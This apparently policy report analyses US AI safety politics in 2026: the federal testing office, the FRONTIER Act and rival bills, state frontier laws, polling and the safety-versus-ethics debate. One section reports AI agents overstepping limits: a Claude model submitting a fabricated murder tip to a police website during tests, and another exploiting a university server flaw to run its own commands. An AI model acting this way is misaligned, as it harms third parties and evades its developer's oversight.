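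Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press notes that his administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their word, and that an AI company can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would have if companies hired their own evaluators. The accord might still have some legal effect, because promises like these can gradually shape what courts and others consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

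On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. Trump described their task as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World", which fits the competition frame. But the force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump separately commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

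### Why CAISI became CAISSI

The office's latest name came from a government-wide change of vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in communications, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The NIST page now titled "Super intelligence" was last changed the next day, and CAISI had become CAISSI by 12 October.

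Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Trump used "super intelligence" for everything that federal law already called AI, which could include spam filters. Arnold & Porter notes that the order changes no statute and places no duties on companies. Trump's science adviser had until late November to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt it.

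This renaming is weaker evidence about the safety frame than the earlier one. In 2025 Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name and changed its tasks at the same time. In 2026 agencies with very different jobs had to adopt the new term. On 13 November, for example, the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programmes would continue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The testing office did move "Innovation" ahead of "Standards" in its name, but both words had been there since 2025.

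### The testing office in 2026

The office lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. One could reasonably object to putting him in charge of testing his former employer, but he also knew the company whose new model had just alarmed the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while still running the rest of NIST, and the office had no permanent director as of early November.

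In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. By August, when members of Congress began asking why, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. The office still published draft guidance on measuring uplift on 24 November, but it covers how to run a test, not how any particular model performed.

Its budget is small by international standards, although press comparisons with the UK AI Security Institute differ. The Associated Press says that the American office gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer says that the British institute has almost six times as much. The main difference is in how they count the American money. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the office is spending over two years:

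Associated Press: $10 million × 8 = $80 million

Transformer: ($10 million + $5 million) × 6 = $90 million

Transformer describes the British budget as "almost" six times the American office's, so both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. One-eighth of the British budget is the better figure for the American office's regular funding, and one-sixth is the better figure for what it could spend in 2026.

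The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI did. The reports are an incomplete measure of CAISI's work, because companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's tests are classified, but they suggest that the British institute was more useful to American companies than their own government's testers were.

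CISA, one of the agencies in charge of the new framework, has not had a Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir's LoSapio to head CISA* reports that Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, after the November midterm elections.

### Should the White House run the tests?

By autumn the White House was taking closer control of CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The reports may describe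 the same plan at different stages.

Critics fear that the president's staff could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that decisions with such large public consequences need a public explanation.

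The spring's events support the critics' general worry, but they also show that the Commerce Department gave the office little protection. The White House removed Burns and the administration stopped the model reports while the office was formally under Lutnick. According to CNA, Lutnick had also invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage it. Moving three officials would make political influence easier, but that influence already existed.

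Supporters of the change think being closer to Trump could give the testers more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the office's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Transformer's account of the Mythos dispute lends some support to this view, since most of the people who decided what to do about the model were close to the president and the testers were not. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides the office's regular budget.

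Britain's experience suggests that an institute with access to political leaders can still be a useful tester. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and companies still report weaknesses that her colleagues find. An American tester in the White House might have the same influence. But unless the administration lets CAISSI publish its assessments again, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the president's staff have followed the evidence or changed it.

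## Have Congress, the states and the public taken up the safety frame?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on severe harm from frontier models. Members of both parties had written federal bills with much the same purpose, but Congress had passed none. In polls, most Americans preferred safety rules to speed, though few of the questions were about catastrophe.

### From an office to a duty

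The early safety bills in Congress dealt with the government's testing office rather than AI companies. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who left "safety" out of the name of his proposed centre. Neither bill would have required developers to submit models for testing, and both expired without a floor vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

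Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). The dangers the bill covers include loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and a developer that deployed a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Senate has not passed the bill.

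Obernolte tried again with a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the office's regular budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

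The draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

### The FRONTIER Act

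The safety rules for developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, counts three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do one of these things:

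- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, which would exempt much military use.

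A company's duties depend on its size. The figures for revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
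| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

The two outside checks assess different things. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the annual audit certifies only that a large developer is complying with the framework it chose. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The Seoul commitments had the same problem. The licensed verifiers would judge whether the safeguards are good enough, but only at the very largest companies.

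The standard for "good enough" is a comparison. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how probable and how large each is. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and should bring $2 billion in benefits. If a verifier simply multiplied, the expected loss would be:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

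The model would pass. But nobody can estimate that one-in-a-thousand figure with much confidence, and the people who might die in the disaster may not be the ones who benefit. The definition also gives no rule for weighing deaths against money. A verifier would have a lot of discretion, and a developer that sincerely expected AI to cure most diseases could justify almost any risk.

The computing threshold is also a problem because officials can raise it by regulation but cannot lower it as training becomes more efficient. The bill does count later rounds of training, so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

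Developers would have to report some incidents that harmed nobody, such as losing control of a model or discovering that it had deceived them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The rogue agent incidents of summer 2026 fit this provision much better than they fit Trump's order.

The main enforcer would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This officer would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, FAI notes. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's contained such a power. Yet the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria"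 (ARI, 2026). A statute would at least give officials a standard to meet, which companies could cite in court.

The bill had not become law by December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

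### Rival bills

Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, worked on their own bill in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote on 10 September that they might introduce the bill within a week. Their draft would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It can cover dangers that legislators didn't think to list, but companies may not learn exactly what it requires until a court rules.

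*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the talks largely followed researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction, a fear that federal agencies had hardly mentioned in 2020. But the senators went home for the election without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

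In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

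AI companies have written proposals as well. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, because officials had held back its models under export controls for months, but the requirement may still be reasonable, since a judge would have to see evidence.

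On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline. It includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The states' numbers

California's legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

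A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size but requires much less of their developers. They must publish safety information, including how they plan to prevent a disaster, and report serious incidents. They may not punish whistleblowers. The law has no shutdown requirement.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds annual audits. California also went further in 2026, when Newsom signed a law requiring a state agency to designate, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, LaCasse reports.

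| Law or bill | Harm | Models | Developers with the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Any developer of such a model |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Those that spent more than $100 million on computing |
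| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Anthropic's proposals | The same as SB 53 | "Very large" models | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

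Much of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk comes almost word for word from California's. Anthropic's draft also uses the same two numbers, 50 people and $1 billion, so they have become something like the standard legal measure of an AI catastrophe.

The tests for companies vary more. Northlight, an invented developer, has spent $150 million training a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company earned $120 million last year and $150 million over three years. It spent $1.2 billion on AI research last year and $2 billion over three years.

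- SB 1047 would have covered Northlight fully, because its model passes both the computing and the cost tests.
- Under SB 53, Northlight is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must report incidents but need not publish a safety framework. New York's amended law uses the same $500 million revenue test.
- The Great American AI Act draft would also have spared it the main duties. The draft's threshold was $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as Roll Call reports.
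- The FRONTIER Act would make it a large developer, with a public framework and a yearly audit.
- Anthropic's proposals would cover it because of its research spending.

If Northlight had no product or revenue but spent $3 billion a year trying to build the world's most capable model, it would no longer count as large under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. It would have to do little more than report on its models and any incidents. A revenue test spares small companies, but it would also spare this large one, even though leaving a model unsold doesn't make it less dangerous. Anthropic's proposals avoid this gap because a company can count as large without meeting the revenue test, which the FRONTIER Act requires.

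California, New York and Illinois are atypical. Thirty-one states had set up committees to study AI, and *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reports from the 18 that had published them. The reports acknowledged risks but tended to discuss them cursorily, and consistently gave more weight to benefits. The innovation frame was therefore still the usual starting point in most states.

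### Who should make the rules?

Preemption has divided people who otherwise agree about safety. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years, and Congress could then renew it. States would keep their rules on how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal responsibilities.

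Supporters make much the same case for uniform rules as the White House. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the draft's Republican backers, said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through a patchwork of state laws, according to MeriTalk. But OpenAI describes the laws of those three states as harmonised approaches, which is some evidence against a patchwork, at least on frontier safety. Knapp argues that these laws are becoming a national standard in practice. They could still diverge, since Illinois has already added audits and California plans its own system of verifiers.

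Opponents object that the draft would override more state protections than it would provide. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was so sweeping. Two of the California laws it would override require summaries of training data and watermarks on AI-generated content. Neither deals with catastrophes, so stronger federal rules on catastrophic risk would not replace them.

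MeriTalk reports that the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states".

By November the sponsors were moving towards a compromise in which federal law sets a floor. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict, and the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. This approach addresses the safety groups' concerns but gives companies less of the uniformity they wanted. Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would both override some state laws. If Republicans will support federal duties only in exchange for preemption, a bill that sets only a floor may not win a majority.

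### What the public wants

Campaigners most often cite polling that asks people to weigh safety against speed. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

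The four-in-five figure matches a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 adults in April and May 2025. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development.

The margin is too large to be an accident of wording, but the question doesn't isolate the safety frame. Because it included data security, someone worried about identity theft would choose the same answer as someone worried about engineered viruses. The question also didn't mention competition with China, the usual argument in Washington for moving fast. People answered almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the survey can't show how the events of 2026 affected their views.

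Ordinary harms and distrust of government also explain some of the unease. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports the network's 2026 polling, in which most Americans expected AI to take away jobs and nearly two-thirds thought government policy would probably not make sure that AI is used appropriately. People can hold both views and want strict rules without thinking about losing control of AI.

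There is less evidence about how legislators respond to different ways of presenting AI. In a field experiment with an AI policy think tank, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 state legislators. They compared stories with expert information, and messages about AI's ethical side with messages about its economic side. Legislators were about as likely to follow up on emails with stories as on emails with expert information. The experiment did not include a safety message, so it can't show whether a warning about catastrophe would have drawn more attention than one about bias or jobs. Repeating the experiment with such a message would be an easy way to find out.

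### Divisions within the parties

Republicans are split mainly over whether any federal rule is worth the burden on industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder AI companies. Hawley wants compulsory testing and has opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. Maloy wants outside checks and a role for the states. Obernolte is harder to describe as a rebel, because the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes him as close to Trump's political base and notes that Trump has endorsed him several times. Even Cruz, who has helped lead his party's efforts against AI regulation, said after the election that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to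 WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Democrats mostly agree that companies need binding rules but disagree about how strict those rules should be. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Pramila Jayapal would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers federal standards with independent audits before release. The dangers she lists include loss of control and agents that escape their testing environments.

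Lawmakers also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI, but WFTV found that senators about to lead existing committees were cautious or noncommittal. Some incoming House chairs had similar doubts and lobbied against the idea. Members of both parties did form a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. More than two dozen joined, and they plan to help write bills and investigate AI failures as they happen.

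### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

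The exit poll is weak evidence for the safety frame because its question combined AI and data centres. A voter angry about electricity prices or nearby construction would have given the same answer as one afraid of rogue AI. The ballot measures suggest that many voters had data centres in mind. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on catastrophic risk, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that influenced voters.

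Industry and safety groups both put money into the campaign, and leading AI companies and their investors financed opposite sides. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. It is hard to credit either group with much of the result, because the swing to the Democrats was large and had many other causes.

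The new majorities are still too small to make safety law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to find four Republicans if they stayed united. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes:

Senate: 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans

House: 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans

Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, since Hawley, Cruz and others have already worked on bills, but finding eleven who would defy Trump on AI is much harder. Wiblin expects that smaller measures could attract enough Republicans, and suggests whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and perhaps a shutdown requirement like the one Newsom vetoed in 2024.

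## Does the safety frame compete with the ethics frame?

People who read warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to worry any less about biased or intrusive AI. The warnings might still take legislators' time and public money away from those problems, but there is much less evidence on that. The two frames also lead to different rules, because their advocates have different victims in mind and rely on different kinds of evidence.

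### Different victims, different evidence

| | Ethics frame | Safety frame |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A hiring tool rejects qualified people; an agency misuses personal data | A model helps someone make a weapon; an agent breaks into a computer unprompted |
| Victims | Particular people, often from groups that already face discrimination | The public at large, including people not yet born |
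| Timing | Now, through systems already in use | Sometimes now, but the worst harms would come later, from more capable models |
| Evidence | Records of decisions, audits, complaints, lawsuits | Laboratory tests, incident reports, expert forecasts |
| Remedies | Rules for each use, notice, appeal, compensation | Tests before release, safeguards, power to stop a model |
| Agencies | Consumer, employment, housing and financial regulators | The testing office at NIST, the NSA, CISA, the Department of Energy |

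Ethics and safety advocates propose different remedies in large part because they have different evidence. An ethics advocate can take a hiring tool's past decisions and check how often it rejected equally qualified men and women. Safety advocates have no record of past AI catastrophes to check, so they rely on tests of what a model can do and on expert judgement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a frequently cited survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Because that figure is a measure of opinion, someone used to counting rejected applicants may reasonably consider it weak evidence. A safety advocate may reasonably reply that better data would arrive too late.

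Safety remedies and ethics remedies cannot replace each other. Unfair treatment often appears only when a particular employer or bank uses a model on its own applicants, so a test before release would miss much of it. A simple program that sorts job applications may also use far too little computation to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An appeal or compensation helps someone whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan, but is little use after an engineered epidemic.

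### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The message appeared to come from a witness who had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. There was no witness, and the page didn't describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

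Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive". They didn't rule out sending forms. The model's false tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October.

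In the safety frame, the main problem is that an agent acted on a real system in a way its developer hadn't intended, and the developer took more than two months to notice. The harm was negligible, but weak monitoring could matter a great deal with a more capable agent. The natural remedies are better monitoring, changes to training and less access to the live internet. Anthropic has since extended an internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations.

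The false tip is not the best example of an AI system defying its developer, because nothing in Haiku's instructions specifically stopped it from sending the form. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the incidents it disclosed that week as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. A clearer case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to complete the calculations.

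In the ethics frame, the first people to consider are the victim's family, the investigators and any local resident the police might have questioned because of an invented sighting. Anthropic had also used a public service as a test site without asking. The police objected to being told late, and to "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

It is also unclear who should answer for the tip. Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give the police a false report, but it applies to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out. A model isn't a person, and by Anthropic's account the company didn't know about the tip for more than two months. Ethics advocates would want a rule that makes somebody responsible and requires that the people affected be told promptly.

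The model's reason for sending the tip matters more in the safety frame. Anthropic said the transcript suggested that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If that is right, better instructions might have prevented the problem, whereas a model that set out to mislead the police would be much harder to trust with any task. The reason makes little difference to the police, because a false tip can waste an investigator's time either way.

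People using either frame could support a duty to report such incidents quickly. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that immediate disclosure was "not optional" for AI companies. But the two groups might write different reporting laws. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical safety incidents, including a developer's loss of control over a model. One stray web form probably would not count. A law drafted by civil-rights lawyers would more likely cover the false tip, but it might not cover a model that evaded its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone outside the company.

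### Who says that catastrophe is a distraction?

Critics of the safety frame often argue that talk of extinction takes limited attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming, and that it also suits large companies. They say that when a firm warns about its future products, it makes them sound powerful while regulators leave its present products alone.

The argument that the two frames compete predates ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article by the researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo, who worried that misguided fears would divert resources. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* in 2023, asking readers to focus on "real harm" over "end-of-humanity hype". In October that year Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical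 harms first shifts resources and legislative attention.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors also advised people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about how the public discusses large risks). They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and said that discussing actual risks was more constructive.

Not all large companies have behaved as the second claim predicts. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also complained in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Meta let anyone download its models' weights, so it had more to lose from licensing than a company that kept its weights private. Altman's record fits the critics' suspicion better. In 2023 he signed the extinction statement and asked for a licensing agency, which Congress was unlikely to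 create soon. Two years later, he opposed requiring approval before a model's release.

### Do people have a limited supply of worry?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They found all the participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

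The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

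The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted p-values account for that number. Without the adjustment, about three or four of 69 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none of the effects were real.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
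| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
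| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes for immediate harm are positive, though only one of those six is significant after adjustment. If catastrophe distracted people from immediate harm, the changes should be negative. In every group, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less. The result just misses significance after adjustment, so it deserves more attention than the others. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi report an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for the Study 3 estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The usual 95 per cent range is then roughly:

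0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.2 to +0.4

A small distraction effect would fit that range, but a fall of 0.42 would not.

These experiments are good tests of how one set of headlines affects individuals within a single survey, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a committee chairman with time for only one hearing has to choose. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

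Talking about present harms may even be the better way for campaigners to raise concern about AI in general. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message tests that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning or policy organisations, and the most effective message need not describe the greatest danger. But their results and the survey experiments both suggest that safety advocates have little to gain by belittling present harms.

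### Time, money and mandates

The record on public policy is mixed. Biden's order of October 2023 contained long provisions on both catastrophic risks and civil rights, even though it was a likely place for the first to crowd out the second. Two days later, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. They might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction, so the announcement rules out only the strongest form of the distraction argument, that such talk eliminates funding for present harms.

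The best evidence that the two frames compete comes from the institute at NIST. In June 2025 Lutnick kept its tests for weapons and cyberattack risks but left out discrimination and privacy. An official can drop civil-rights work more easily when the office has other respectable work to continue. But the administration objected to the fairness work on ideological grounds, and NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement. The ethics frame lost ground mainly because the new government disliked it, and safety advocates had not asked for the security tests to be kept at the expense of the fairness work.

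A better test would compare committees or agencies that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not, counting each group's hearings, staff and spending on discrimination and privacy before and after. It would have to account for changes in party control, which affected both subjects in 2025.

### The words OpenAI used

The clearest evidence of one vocabulary outgrowing the other comes from a company. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025, and also its research publications. They counted words for 75 concepts. These are some of their counts for the website:

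| Words | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The researchers also used software to group phrases with similar meanings into topics, which they labelled by hand. On the website, topics such as governance, security and transparency clustered around safety, and ethics was never the central topic. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven contained a word such as "ethics" or "ethical" in the text.

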